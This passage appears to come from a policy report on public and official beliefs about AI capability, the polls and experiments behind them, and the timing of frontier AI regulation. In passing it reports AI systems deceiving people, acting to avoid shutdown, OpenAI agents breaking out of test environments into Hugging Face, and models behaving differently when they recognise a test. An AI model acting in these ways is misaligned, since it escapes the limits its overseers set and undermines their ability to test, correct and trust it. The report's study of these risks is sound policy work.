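In the same poll, respondents went through a list of abilities and said whether AI had each one now, would gain it within some number of years, or never would. Bryson Gillette scored the answers out of 16, and 24% of respondents got at least 12 right, 61% got 8 to 11, and 15% got 7 or fewer. Many knew that AI could recommend films and translate accurately, and that it could not run a successful company. Just under half knew that it could deceive people, and fewer knew that it could act to avoid being shut down, a behavior Jack Clark had discussed with House members three months earlier.

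Some of the answers the pollsters counted as correct are debatable. One was that AI cannot feel genuine emotions, which is partly a philosophical question, and the evidence that models resist shutdown came from artificial tests.

People who scored higher on the test were more cautious about AI. Of the top scorers, 71% thought developers should never build expert-level AI, or should build it only after confirming that people could control it, compared with 45% of the lowest scorers. The test's content partly explains this link, because someone who knows that AI can deceive people has one more reason to worry about it. But people who rated their own knowledge as advanced or expert were among the groups most likely to support unrestricted development, at 46%, as were low scorers, at 39%.

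Confidence is therefore a poor substitute for tested knowledge, but it is all that the surveys of British MPs and American local officials measured. Britain's official figures on the public have the same weakness. Between November 2025 and March 2026, the technology department surveyed 30,698 people at randomly chosen addresses. DSIT (2026) reports that 84% of those aged 16 to 19 said they knew a lot or a fair amount about AI, against 48% of those aged 55 to 64 and 9% of those aged 85 or over. Experience with AI also fell with age. Among all adults, 59% had used generative AI in the previous three months.

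In a 2025 survey by the Searchlight Institute, an American think tank, 45% of adults thought ChatGPT looks up an exact answer in a database. Only 28% chose the correct answer, that it predicts words from patterns it has learned. Someone who believes the database explanation would expect a chatbot to be reliable on recorded facts and useless on new problems, which is nearly the reverse of how the early versions behaved.

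### Agreement about the present, disagreement about 2030

*The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026), a study by Anthropic's economists, separated beliefs about the present from beliefs about the future more clearly than any survey of officials has. Anthropic staff and US adults estimated when AI would be able to match a skilled professional at eight tasks, ranging from everyday email to a Nobel-level scientific discovery, whether or not any employer would use it. Park's *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026) summarises the details in Korean. The polling firm Morning Consult surveyed 10,980 adults from its online panel in August 2026, and Anthropic surveyed 1,334 of its own staff the same month.

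The two groups had similar views of what AI could already do, but the staff expected much more progress by 2030. Among the staff, 91% expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by then, compared with 39% of US adults. Over half of the staff expected it to be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then, compared with 5% of US workers.

US adults and Anthropic's staff seemed to largely agree about economics. Sacher and colleagues found that in both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and that the link was about equally strong. The groups' experience with AI did differ. 59% of Anthropic's staff said AI cut a task to a quarter of the time or less, compared with 26% of US adults who used AI at work.

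Staff expectations are not a neutral standard for judging the public's, because Anthropic sells AI, its employees may have a financial interest in rapid progress, and people who expect AI to transform the world are more likely to work there. The expert panel's median date for AGI that spring was 2050, assuming AGI arrived this century. The 39% excludes Americans who answered "don't know". According to Park's summary, 12% to 21% gave that answer, depending on the question, so roughly 31% to 34% of everyone asked expected the discovery by 2030.

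Morning Consult repeated the survey with 7,613 adults in late September, and the figure had risen from 39% to 44%. Between the two surveys, OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra and Jacob Coxon had resigned from Anthropic with a public warning. The surveys can't show whether either event changed people's minds.

These answers are hard to reconcile with the idea that the public expects AGI within a couple of years. If most Americans had seriously believed in 2023 that AI would match people at nearly everything by 2025 or 2028, far more than 5% of workers in 2026 should have expected it to be able to do most of their job by 2030. Different people answered the two surveys, but if both captured real beliefs, the public must have become much more sceptical while AI was improving rapidly. It is more likely that the people who gave short timelines in 2023 did not mean what a specialist would take them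 to mean.

### Jobs

People expect AI to have modest effects on their own work but are more pessimistic about the job market as a whole. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, 64% of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next 20 years, compared with 39% of AI experts, even though the experts expected much faster adoption. Anthropic (2026) surveyed nearly 52,000 Americans in late 2025 and found that job loss was the most common fear about AI in every state. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *Americans expect a jobless AI boom* that in October 2026 Americans still expected AI to speed up economic growth without adding jobs.

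British opinion is similar. *AI and the Future of Work* (2026), by the Policy Institute at King's College London, reports an April poll of 2,000 people that asked about a prediction Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made in 2025. He said AI could eliminate half of all entry-level office jobs within five years, and 56% of respondents thought this likely. Amodei has since softened the prediction.

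In the same poll, 32% of the public thought AI was already mainly replacing workers, and 47% expected it to be doing so in five years. Among senior managers, who were asked about their own organizations, the figures were 15% and 23%. Managers know more about what their firms are doing, but they have reasons to describe AI as a help to staff. The public may be overestimating how much replacement has already happened, as some legislators did with robots in 2017.

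### Where a comparison with officials is possible

Public and official surveys match best in how opinion moved after ChatGPT's release. The Pew Research Center (2026) regularly asks Americans whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more excited or more concerned. The share who were more concerned rose from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in August 2023. Local officials became more pessimistic over nearly the same period.

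| Subject | Public | Officials | How comparable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in mood after ChatGPT | More concerned than excited: 38%, then 52% (Pew Research Center) | Local officials expecting a negative effect by 2100: 35%, then 55% | Direction only, since the questions differ |
| Pace of development in 2023 | 49% of US adults: too fast (Sentience Institute) | Close to half of British MPs: too fast | Similar questions, different countries |
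| Date of human-level AI | Even odds by 2026, asked in 2018 | Security practitioners: 2032, asked in 2026 | Not comparable: eight years apart, with different definitions |
| What AI can do now | 24% scored high on a test (Bryson Gillette) | No general test found | No comparison possible |

Officials look much like the rest of the public on the first two subjects. That is plausible, since most officials learned about ChatGPT from the same news and by trying the same website as everyone else. These surveys don't show whether officials know more than their voters about what AI can do, or whether they expect faster progress.

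Comparing the public with experts does not show how the public compares with officials. In *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks*, Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues (2024) asked 400 registered US voters and 120 AI experts about 18 possible harms. Voters rated the harms as more likely and more serious than the experts did, and more of them wanted development to slow down. The survey included no legislators, who could agree with either group. Its experts were also a small minority of the 8,000 invited.

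### Does public opinion move legislators?

There is little direct evidence that public opinion has influenced officials on AI. In January 2025 YouGov polled 2,344 British adults for Control AI, a group that campaigns on AI risks. Perrigo (2025) reported in *The British Public Wants Stricter AI Rules Than Its Government Does* that 87% would support a law making developers prove their systems safe before release, and 60% would outlaw "smarter-than-human" AI. Control AI released the poll alongside a statement by 16 lawmakers who wanted binding rules. But the lawmakers had presumably agreed to sign before the results came out, and the government kept delaying its AI bill. A year later ministers still relied mainly on existing regulators.

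In the United States, public concern rose years before Congress became active on frontier AI. The Pew Research Center found 50% of Americans more concerned than excited in June 2025 and 52% in June 2026, the same as in August 2023. The burst of federal bills on frontier models came in the summer and autumn of 2026, so the level of concern can't explain the timing, though its urgency might. Representative Bill Foster said that autumn that voters often named AI as their top issue, and voters who have been uneasy for three years may demand action only after a frightening event. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reported in September that most Americans worried AI models would act on their own to harm people. But legislators had read about the same break-ins and resignation, so they and their voters could have become alarmed independently.

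An experiment could separate these explanations. In 2008 the political scientists Daniel Butler and David Nickerson polled voters in New Mexico about a spending proposal and sent a random half of the state's legislators the results for their own districts. Those who received the results were more likely to vote as their constituents wanted. Nobody appears to have published a similar experiment on AI legislation.

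Legislators who do look at AI polls will find support for several policies. The Sentience Institute found that 71% of Americans supported regulation that slows AI development, but 37% said they opposed it when the question asked about opposition. These add up to 108%, so some people must have agreed with whichever statement they saw. Results also depend on the answers offered. The Sentience Institute found that 63% supported a ban on AGI smarter than humans, but when Bryson Gillette offered Americans several options, 30% said developers should never build superhuman AI. CBS News found that Americans wanted to slow AI down without stopping it. A member of Congress could cite one of these polls in support of the Sanders–Casar ban and another in support of the FRONTIER Act.

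## What changes policymakers' beliefs

The best evidence on what changes officials' minds comes from experiments, because researchers can rule out coincidence by choosing at random who hears what. Few experiments have involved legislators, and the main one about AI took place a year before ChatGPT came out.

### Experiments on legislators

In late 2021 the political scientists Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 US state legislative offices, and they published the results in *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting* (2023). Each office received one of six messages at random. Two told a story about AI, two gave expert information with a fact sheet, and two only described the think tank, as a control. Each pair had one message about technological competition and one about ethics. The competition story was about rivalry with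 China, and the ethics story was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of a facial recognition error. The emails also invited legislators to a webinar that December.

Schiff and Schiff counted an office as engaged if someone there clicked on the story or fact sheet, clicked to register for the webinar, or attended it. Engagement was 28% higher with expert information than with the control email, and 34% higher with a story. These are relative increases, so 34% could mean a rise from about 3% of offices to 4%, or from about 30% to 40%. They concluded that stories worked as well as expertise. Engagement was also higher among offices in states that had not yet legislated on AI and in legislatures with more staff and resources.

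A click shows that somebody in the office, perhaps an aide, was curious, but it doesn't establish that a legislator's beliefs changed. Schiff and Schiff didn't measure what legislators believed about AI before and after reading, and people also open stories that confirm what they already think. Even a true story can mislead. Williams's arrest shows that facial recognition can pick the wrong man, but not how often it does so or what other kinds of AI can do.

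*Legislating while Learning* (Zelizer, 2018), an experiment on bills about military veterans, came closer to measuring whether legislators changed their minds. The political scientist Adam Zelizer worked as an intern for the veterans caucus of an unnamed state legislature. Zelizer privately briefed each of 76 legislators on four of 16 pending bills, chosen at random for each legislator, with a printed report on the problem, the current law, the proposed change and the cost. Legislators cosponsored 13.5% of the bills in their briefings and 8.1% of the others. The true difference could be anywhere from one percentage point to nearly ten.

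Legislators who heard in a briefing about a drafting error in one bill were about 17 points less likely to vote for that bill. This suggests the briefings did more than draw attention to bills that legislators would otherwise have ignored, since attention alone would hardly have lowered support. The sponsor had removed the error before the vote, so some legislators were apparently acting on outdated information. This evidence comes from a single bill, which Zelizer picked out for attention after seeing the results.

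Information also spread between colleagues. Sharing an office with a briefed colleague had an effect nearly 80% as large as that of a direct briefing. But briefings mainly moved legislators who already tended to support the sponsor's bills. In *How Responsive Are Legislators to Policy Information?* (2018), a journal article on the experiment, Zelizer concludes that better information made legislators more polarized.

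Legislators can take a political position, such as cosponsoring a bill, without changing their beliefs about the facts. *The Democratic Dilemma among Elites* measured beliefs directly by testing what legislators knew about the effects of proposals on public finances. Their beliefs were inaccurate and biased, and they knew roughly as little as the public did. Expert research made their beliefs more accurate.

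Neither this study nor Zelizer's was about AI. A legislator who reads an analyst's estimate of what a bill will cost learns something fairly reliable. But one AI expert may expect human-level systems in two years and another in fifty, so what a legislator learns about the future of AI depends on which expert gives the briefing.

### Five possible causes

Local officials became more pessimistic about AI between the 2022 and 2023 surveys by Hatz and colleagues, a period that included the release of ChatGPT. Experiments on the public suggest that the officials' pessimism did not come from using it. In *Rage Against the Machine?*, Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2024) studied 1,041 working-age adults in Britain and found that direct experience of generative AI made people more positive about it and did not make them feel more at risk themselves.

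A second experiment compared how experience and information affect opinions about government use of AI. Yotam Margalit and Shir Raviv assigned more than 1,500 workers tasks from either a human manager or an algorithm, according to King's College London's *Study points to opportunity for governments to work with public* (2026). Working for the algorithm affected job satisfaction and performance, but not those opinions. Expert commentary did change them, and the effect was still measurable days later. Reading about benefits made sceptics more supportive, while reading about risks such as racial bias reduced support. If officials respond in the same way, what they heard about ChatGPT in 2023 probably worried them more than trying it did. Using a product can still teach people what it does, and Amy Klobuchar knew that ChatGPT invented polling places because she had seen it happen.

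Of the possible influences on policymakers' beliefs, AI demonstrations have the weakest evidence. Park Geun-hye publicly credited AlphaGo with teaching Koreans the importance of AI, and Lori Trahan named the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model as a reason for backing a bill. Such statements are better evidence than the timing of a policy change soon after a demonstration, because the politician named the cause. But politicians choose reasons that will persuade others, and Park had a new AI fund to justify. No researcher seems to have shown an AI demonstration to a randomly chosen group of officials and compared them with colleagues who had not seen it.

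Records of debates can show how particular people react to incidents. *How New Issues Become Polarized*, by Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, describes how Idaho came in 2019 to regulate algorithms that assess defendants before trial. Several legislators had opposed the bill. Some of them became interested after a witness from the American Civil Liberties Union described a lawsuit over the state's use of algorithms in decisions about Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. The bill eventually passed unanimously.

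The lawsuit was one of several causes. The bill's supporters had also dropped a requirement, which opponents considered unworkable, to show that the algorithms were free of bias. And a trade group for bail insurers, whose business the algorithms threatened, had helped draft the bill and lobbied for it. The best evidence that the 2026 break-in at Hugging Face influenced legislators is what they asked for. Suhas Subramanyam wanted rules on keeping models inside their test environments, which OpenAI had failed to do.

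Warnings can change what people say they believe, at least for a while. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of 89 people at a Harvard book talk on whether AI threatens humanity's survival. Their median estimate of the risk if developers faced no restraint rose from 50% before the event to 70% after it. People who knew less about the subject changed their estimates more. But the survey had no comparison group, and the audience was unusual, since its members had chosen to attend and half already put the risk at 50% or more. The evidence that Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic motivated senators is second-hand.

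Rivalry with another country is the only one of the five that researchers have tested on legislators in a randomized experiment about AI. In the 2021 emails, legislators in both parties engaged no more with messages about competition than with messages about ethics. These were state legislators, who have little to do with foreign policy, so members of Congress might respond differently. In *Conflict scenarios may increase cooperation estimates*, a pilot study with 42 participants, reading about a national conflict driven by AI was associated with a higher estimate of the chance that the United States and China would jointly pause AI development, 19% instead of 13%. This hints that rivalry can make people expect cooperation, but the sample is much too small to rely on. After DeepSeek's release in 2025, members of Congress talked far more about China than about how quickly AI was improving,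 so rivalry seems to have affected their policies more than their estimates of what AI could do.

### Where legislators get technical knowledge

People tend to move toward whatever expert commentary they read, so it matters who informs legislators. From 1972 to 1995 Congress had an agency to inform them, the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which produced about 750 reports. A board with equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans oversaw the agency, and its reports set out policy options without recommending one. AI was among the case studies in a 1985 OTA report on computing research. A new Republican majority ended the agency's funding in 1995 to save about $22 million a year, but Congress never repealed the law that created it.

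Several smaller sources now do parts of its work. In 2019 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, formed a science and technology team that has since published assessments of generative AI. The Congressional Research Service writes background papers and answers members' questions. TechCongress and the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) place technical specialists in congressional offices as fellows, usually for about a year. Stanford has held a boot camp on AI for congressional staff since 2022. For state legislators, Princeton CITP's *The State AI Policy Forum* announces meetings devoted to "knowledge building rather than outcomes". Companies also brief members directly, as Sam Altman did at a dinner in 2023.

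I doubt that keeping the OTA would have made much difference to Congress's understanding of AI before 2020, though supporters of reviving the agency argue that Congress would understand new technology sooner with it. The OTA relied heavily on outside experts, and the experts Congress consulted in 2016 and 2018 mostly thought general systems were far off. A full OTA study also often took 18 months or more. If the time horizon doubles every 3.6 months, as it did in late 2026, an estimate made at the start of an 18-month study would be too low by a factor of 32 by the end. But permanent staff are more likely than fellows who leave after a year to remember earlier testimony, so they could have told members that GPT-3 contradicted what witnesses had said 28 months before.

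Britain and Germany each have an institution that Congress lacks. Britain's AI Security Institute tests models itself, and by the time of its *Frontier AI Trends Report* it had studied more than 30 frontier systems, including their abilities in hacking, chemistry and biology. It is part of a government department, so it works for ministers first, and it needs companies' cooperation to test models before release. The German parliament has had its own technology assessment office since 1990, run by researchers at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology. The office published a paper on ChatGPT in April 2023, less than five months after the product's release. It reviews research and consults experts instead of testing models, so a legislator would learn less from it than from the British institute about what the newest model can do. But because it works for legislators of all parties, it would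 be more useful for checking a minister's claims.

### Officials who consult AI

Officials now also learn from AI itself. Axios' *AI use surges among policymakers* (2026) reports on a survey of 2,060 federal policymakers and senior staff, in which 27% said AI informs their perspective on a topic, up from 17% in 2025. That put AI level with experts and web searches as a source. Six in ten used AI at least once a day, and background research on policy was the most common purpose.

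The figures come from Penta Group, a consulting firm that uses AI in the research it sells, and Penta gave them exclusively to Axios. The firm does not appear to have published the survey, and the article does not explain how Penta found its respondents. The 17% is also hard to trace, since Penta Group's *AI Policy Landscape Presentation* (2025), from June of that year, does not include it. The presentation describes policymakers' use of AI as very limited. Translation was the most common use, at 51%, which suggests that many respondents worked in Brussels. The presentation therefore can't confirm the increase in Washington.

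Congressional speeches and written remarks offer a partial check on what officials say about themselves. Decker estimates in *Who Uses AI in Congress?* that AI largely wrote 3% of floor speeches and 26% of "extensions of remarks", the written items that members add to the official record. The extensions are often congratulations and commendations, so the heaviest use is in text with little effect on policy. Such estimates are rough and miss officials who use AI for research but write the text themselves.

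Daily use should help officials understand what current models do well and badly, but they learn little from it about what the next ones will do. In Penta's survey, 69% of Republicans and 57% of Democrats used AI every day, while 5% of Republicans and 13% of Democrats avoided it altogether. Officials who ask a chatbot about AI policy are consulting a product made by a company they may have to regulate.

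### Do companies distort what officials believe?

Critics accuse AI companies of misleading officials by exaggerating AI's benefits to society or its dangers. Companies do have access to officials. In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) studied six hearings of a Senate Judiciary subcommittee in 2023 and 2024, with 21 witnesses and 15 hours of testimony, and found that participants "overwhelmingly represent the technology industry". Leach argues that the stories they told made some kinds of regulation seem impractical or even anti-American. In *Mapping the AI Ecosystem*, Veeraraghavan and Dinesh tracked lobbying meetings and spending and also found strong industry influence.

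Access does not prove that officials came to believe anything false. Industry witnesses also disagree with one another. The last of the six hearings, titled "Insiders' Perspectives", featured former employees of OpenAI, Google and Meta, several of whom criticized how companies handled safety. Leach assumes that AI models only copy patterns and never learn or understand. Anyone who assumes this will regard many claims about AI's abilities as hype, including some that the systems of late 2026 have borne out.

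There is good evidence that companies encourage exaggerated ideas of what AI can do. Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* describes how a company tests a model on a narrow task, such as a set of difficult science questions, and then claims that the model can reason. The brief advises officials to ask what the company is claiming, what it tested, and whether the two match. The clearest case of such a claim reaching a senior official is Ursula von der Leyen's forecast for 2026. The scientists who asked her to retract it said the European Commission had relied on statements by the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia.

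It is harder to establish that companies have exaggerated danger. A company might do so to make its product seem powerful or to win rules that smaller rivals cannot afford to follow. The case that best fits this suspicion is OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-2, because it released the full model nine months later, saying it had found no strong evidence of misuse. But OpenAI could not have known how people would use the model, so caution explains the decision as well as publicity does. Companies have also understated danger, as when Jack Clark reassured a House member a year before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

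Company experts have also led officials to expect too little of AI. In 2018, Intel and Nvidia executives told House members that machines would take decades to pass the Turing test, even though their firms stood to gain from excitement about AI. They were probably giving their honest opinion, which most researchers shared, and an independent adviser might well have said the same.

Independent advice also has to be funded. In late 2023 Politico reported that Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and other companies were helping to pay for AI fellows in Senate offices through the AAAS. It had already reported that Open Philanthropy, a foundation worried about catastrophic risks from AI, was funding fellows through another programme. Critics thought the corporate funding would make Congress too friendly to the industry and that Open Philanthropy's would make it too frightened of distant dangers. Neither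 report showed that a fellow had changed a member's beliefs, and in both cases the offices gained staff who understood the technology.

### Party and belief

After the email experiment, Schiff and Schiff invited the same legislatures to take a survey, and 129 legislators from 44 states answered in late 2021 and early 2022. Jacobson and colleagues compared the answers by party.

| Answer | Democrats | Republicans |
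|---|---|---|
| AI's social and ethical risks are a major concern | 76% | 70% |
| Would support privacy legislation | 70% | 61% |
| Risks of self-driving vehicles outweigh benefits | 28% | 31% |
| Risks of automating jobs outweigh benefits | 30% | 18% |
| Risks of police use of AI outweigh benefits | 51% | 18% |
| Risks of autonomous weapons outweigh benefits | 65% | 29% |
| Prefer formal government regulation to lighter oversight | 67% | 38% |

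Only about 2% of those invited took part. With roughly 43 Democrats and 84 Republicans, chance alone can produce a gap of about 18 points between the parties. The gaps on police, weapons and formal regulation are larger than that, but the one on jobs is not. With so few respondents, the survey could also have missed a moderate party difference on the questions where legislators seemed to agree.

Legislators of both parties worried about AI in general but disagreed about what government should do and about some uses, including by police and in weapons. Their disagreement over those uses need not reflect different beliefs about the technology. Two legislators can agree on how often facial recognition makes mistakes and still weigh those mistakes differently against the crimes it helps solve. The published results don't show whether the parties disagreed about how capable AI was or how fast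 it was improving. The best evidence on that question is *What Washington Says About AGI*, which found members of both parties in Congress taking AGI seriously.

State votes also suggest that party differences depend mainly on the specific policy. In 2019, Illinois legislators of both parties supported a law requiring employers to tell job applicants when AI would assess their video interviews. Two years later, a proposal to make some employers report applicants' race drew Republican opposition. In Colorado, a 2021 bill on discrimination by insurers' algorithms passed on a party-line vote. The next year, several vocal opponents of that bill supported one restricting facial recognition in schools and policing. They are unlikely to have changed their whole view of AI in a year, but the second bill was less focused on race, and all six academics who testified supported it. Jacobson and colleagues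 studied only bills that passed, so they may have missed cases where party conflict blocked a bill.

Party affiliation could still affect future beliefs by influencing whom legislators trust. When legislators were asked whose advice on AI mattered most, Republicans ranked private companies much higher than Democrats did, while Democrats gave more weight to the federal government, international bodies and academics. But on specific questions about ethics or security, both parties ranked academics equally high.

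Another of Zelizer's experiments suggests that discussion can reduce partisan mistrust. A bipartisan caucus of first-term legislators chose bills at random to discuss at its meetings. Before any discussion, legislators were less likely to support a bill from the other party than one from their own, even when the two sponsors' voting records were equally close to theirs. Discussion nearly removed this difference, and cosponsorship rose most among members of the party opposite the sponsor's.

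## What slow understanding means for the timing of regulation

Scholars were arguing about when to regulate new technologies long before deep learning. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge described the problem now called Collingridge's dilemma. Early in a technology's life, "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen." By the time the harm is clear, whole industries depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. In one of the book's cases, engines and refineries had come to depend on lead in petrol by the time governments wanted it removed. Collingridge doubted that better forecasting would help and advised governments to prefer decisions they could cheaply reverse.

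The pacing problem is the tendency of technology to change faster than law. The American legal scholar Gary Marchant gave two reasons for it in *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (2011). Legislators write rules for existing technology and seldom revisit them, and legislatures, agencies and courts have become slower.

Collingridge's dilemma is about what anybody can know, so officials would face it even if they had no belief lag. The pacing problem is mostly about response lag. The two can lead to opposite advice about waiting, which has some value if officials don't yet know what a technology will do, because they may learn, but only adds to the delay if they already know and their procedures are slow.

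### What can change during an 18-month phase-in

Many laws give companies time to prepare, and AI keeps improving in the meantime. If the length of task AI can handle doubles every *d* months, it grows by a factor of 2^(*L*/*d*) during a phase-in of *L* months. This is the same formula as for how far an outdated belief falls short, with *L* now the length of the phase-in. The table uses a phase-in of 18 months, the delay before most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would start. Its doubling times are seven months, METR's original estimate; four months, close to METR's rate for models since 2023; and 3.6 months, METR's latest figure.

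| Doubling time | Doublings in 18 months | Growth in task length | A one-week horizon becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 2.6 | 6-fold | 6 working weeks |
| 4 months | 4.5 | 23-fold | 23 working weeks |
| 3.6 months | 5 | 32-fold | 32 working weeks |

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act, a law on frontier models, in June 2025, but the act doesn't take effect until 1 January 2027. In those 18 months, the leading models' time horizon grew 20-fold to 27-fold, from between one and a half and two hours to about a working week.

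Many of the harms that AI laws address have little to do with task length, so a 32-fold increase in task length doesn't make a law 32 times more out of date. Screening a job application takes a person only minutes, but software that does it unfairly is still harmful. A model that explains how to grow a virus may be dangerous after one answer. Task length matters more for laws on agents, because agents that work unsupervised for days have more opportunity to do damage.

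The length of task that AI agents can complete also varies greatly by field, and METR expects it to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work. METR has also found that agents do much worse when people judge the whole result than when a computer checks it. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a study of coding agents inside the company, found similar unevenness. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents completed 46% of research tasks of two to four hours without help, but failed 75% of complex coding tasks in inference (running finished models).

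Naam argues that the horizon on OpenAI's internal work also grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend predicts. If so, the table overstates how much a law on everyday use of AI would have to deal with. But AI has also been improving at work that needs judgment. Newsroom America reports that METR rated AI-designed evaluations "clearly below the bar" a year ago and now rates those by Anthropic's Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar".

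AI can also be capable of a task well before organizations use it for that task. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argues that AI will take decades to transform the economy because organizations adopt new tools slowly, especially where mistakes are dangerous. Lawmakers may therefore have years longer than the table suggests to regulate AI in hospitals. They don't have that extra time to regulate what happens inside AI companies, because those companies use their own models first.

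### Is belief the bottleneck?

If officials regulate late because they don't understand AI, better briefings should speed them up. In *Politicians have got no hope when it comes to AI*, Alan Rusbridger, a former editor of *The Guardian*, argues that ignorance is the problem. He recalls Representative Steve King asking Google's chief executive about trouble with an iPhone, which Apple makes, and Senator Ted Stevens explaining in 2006 that the internet was "a series of tubes". He also points out that few British MPs understood the financial derivatives behind the crash of 2008. But regulators and bank boards did not understand them either, so ignorance among MPs can't be the whole explanation. His evidence on MPs' knowledge of AI is weaker still, because it rests on ChatGPT, which named one MP when he asked how many of the 650 have the expertise to question AI companies.

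In the foreword to the practitioner survey by Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general, and Philip Reiner, who runs IST, write that national security officials have judged AI largely correctly but that their institutions have not acted on that judgment. They call this a "gap between judgment and action". Survey respondents said that no mechanism exists for acting on a warning that people were losing control of an AI system.

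The survey supports the second half of this claim better than the first. Its respondents already worked on AI, and many thought their colleagues still underestimated how fast it was developing. They also disagreed about policy. When asked to weigh speed of development against safety, 38% wanted a balance, 32% leaned towards safety and 29% towards speed.

In June 2024 Senators Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar introduced the Take It Down Act, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI. It passed the Senate unanimously and the House by 409 votes to 2, and became law within 11 months. In September 2026 the same two senators were negotiating a bill on frontier AI. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that the talks were at a standstill three weeks after Jacob Coxon's warning. Cruz said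 the two sides had no agreement on the bill and that any committee vote would have to wait until after the election. Both senators thought frontier AI serious enough to legislate on. Fake intimate images are easier to understand than frontier models, but they are also easier to agree about, because almost nobody defends them.

Committee boundaries are a less convincing explanation. The Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group wrote in 2024 that AI "does not neatly fall into the jurisdiction of any single committee", which makes a broad bill harder to write. But House committees approved 11 AI bills in the summer of 2026, and none reached the floor. Committee boundaries don't explain why those bills stalled, because party leaders decide what the House votes on.

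Lobbying is hard to separate from honest disagreement. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required safety measures for the largest models. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. Newsom said the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller ones might be just as dangerous. The companies may have influenced him, but the objection was reasonable, and independent researchers had raised it too. A year later Newsom signed SB 53, a narrower law on the same subject.

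Policymakers' beliefs about AI capability were probably the main obstacle to regulation before ChatGPT, when Congress hardly discussed general-purpose models. By autumn 2026 the people drafting frontier bills understood the problem well enough to write detailed rules, and disagreement explains more of the delay. Members' beliefs could still affect the votes, because a few informed members can write a bill, but passing one takes a majority in each chamber and usually 60 votes in the Senate. Many members had said little in public about what they thought AI could do.

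### The costs of acting early and late

A government that regulates early may regulate the wrong thing, as the European Commission did in 2021 when it sorted AI by intended purpose. An early rule can also give false comfort, as Newsom said SB 1047 would, or burden companies for no benefit. Firms that have paid to comply may then oppose changes to the rule, so laws can become entrenched just as technologies do.

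Some of the harm from acting late is permanent. After DeepSeek published R1, no government could recall the copies people had downloaded, so a law passed then to require testing before release would have come too late for R1. Firms may also have built products that a later law forces them to redesign, a problem Collingridge described in the case of lead in petrol.

A simple model shows how the two risks compare. Let *p* be the chance that a serious harm happens before a later rule could take effect, and *H* the cost of that harm. Let *q* be the chance that an early rule rests on a wrong picture of the technology, and *W* the cost of such a rule. Suppose a well-aimed rule would prevent the harm at little cost and a badly aimed one would not prevent it at all. Acting early is then worthwhile if

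(1 − *q*) × *p* × *H* > *q* × *W*

If the drafters are as likely to be right as wrong, the expected harm *pH* only has to exceed *W*. If they are wrong four times in five, *pH* has to exceed four times *W*. Nobody has reliable values for these quantities in AI. But legislators can reduce *q* by choosing rules that assume less about future systems, or reduce *W* by choosing rules that are easy to change.

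### Capability triggers and government testing

A law can impose duties that take effect once a model demonstrates a specified dangerous ability in testing. This shortens the delay in responding, because legislators do not need to vote again. They also rely less on forecasts, since they need to know which ability would be dangerous but not when models will have it.

The best evidence for capability triggers comes from a company's voluntary policy. In May 2025 Anthropic put stricter safeguards on Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training make biological or chemical weapons. The trigger worked without anyone predicting when a model would reach that point. But Anthropic wrote the policy, ran the tests and interpreted the results itself, so the case doesn't show that a trigger would work on a company that wanted to avoid it.

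The main objection is that regulators would have to measure the ability reliably. Kinniment and colleagues wrote in the title of their November update that capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Suppose a law applied to any model with an 80% time horizon of eight hours. Naam calculates that METR's trend put the best models well over that limit on 1 September 2026, at 26.7 hours, while OpenAI's data on its own work implied about 12 minutes. Smaller choices of method could also push an unchanged model over a legal limit. ErnestScribbler found that taking account of people's failed attempts at METR's tasks would raise horizons by 28% to 47%. Tests of particular dangers, such as help with weapons, would suit a law better than a general score, though models that recognise a test may behave differently in it.

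Government testing bodies mainly shorten the lag between what a new model can do and what officials believe it can do, since officials no longer have to rely on companies to tell them. In 2025 testers at the American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation also found two previously unknown security flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, which OpenAI said it fixed within one business day. About three-quarters of the security practitioners surveyed by Tkeshelashvili and colleagues rated testing and evaluation as effective against catastrophic risk, the best result for any measure in the survey.

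But OpenAI had given the testers access voluntarily and could have ignored their findings. The American centre belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology. *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue* (Baird, 2026) notes that the institute is a place for building consensus standards and has no regulatory role. A government can therefore learn quickly that a model is dangerous and still have no power to stop its release. Testing also carries risks. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues include a security incident that Britain's AI Security Institute reported in August among the summer's cases of models breaking out of their limits.

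### Incident reports and audits

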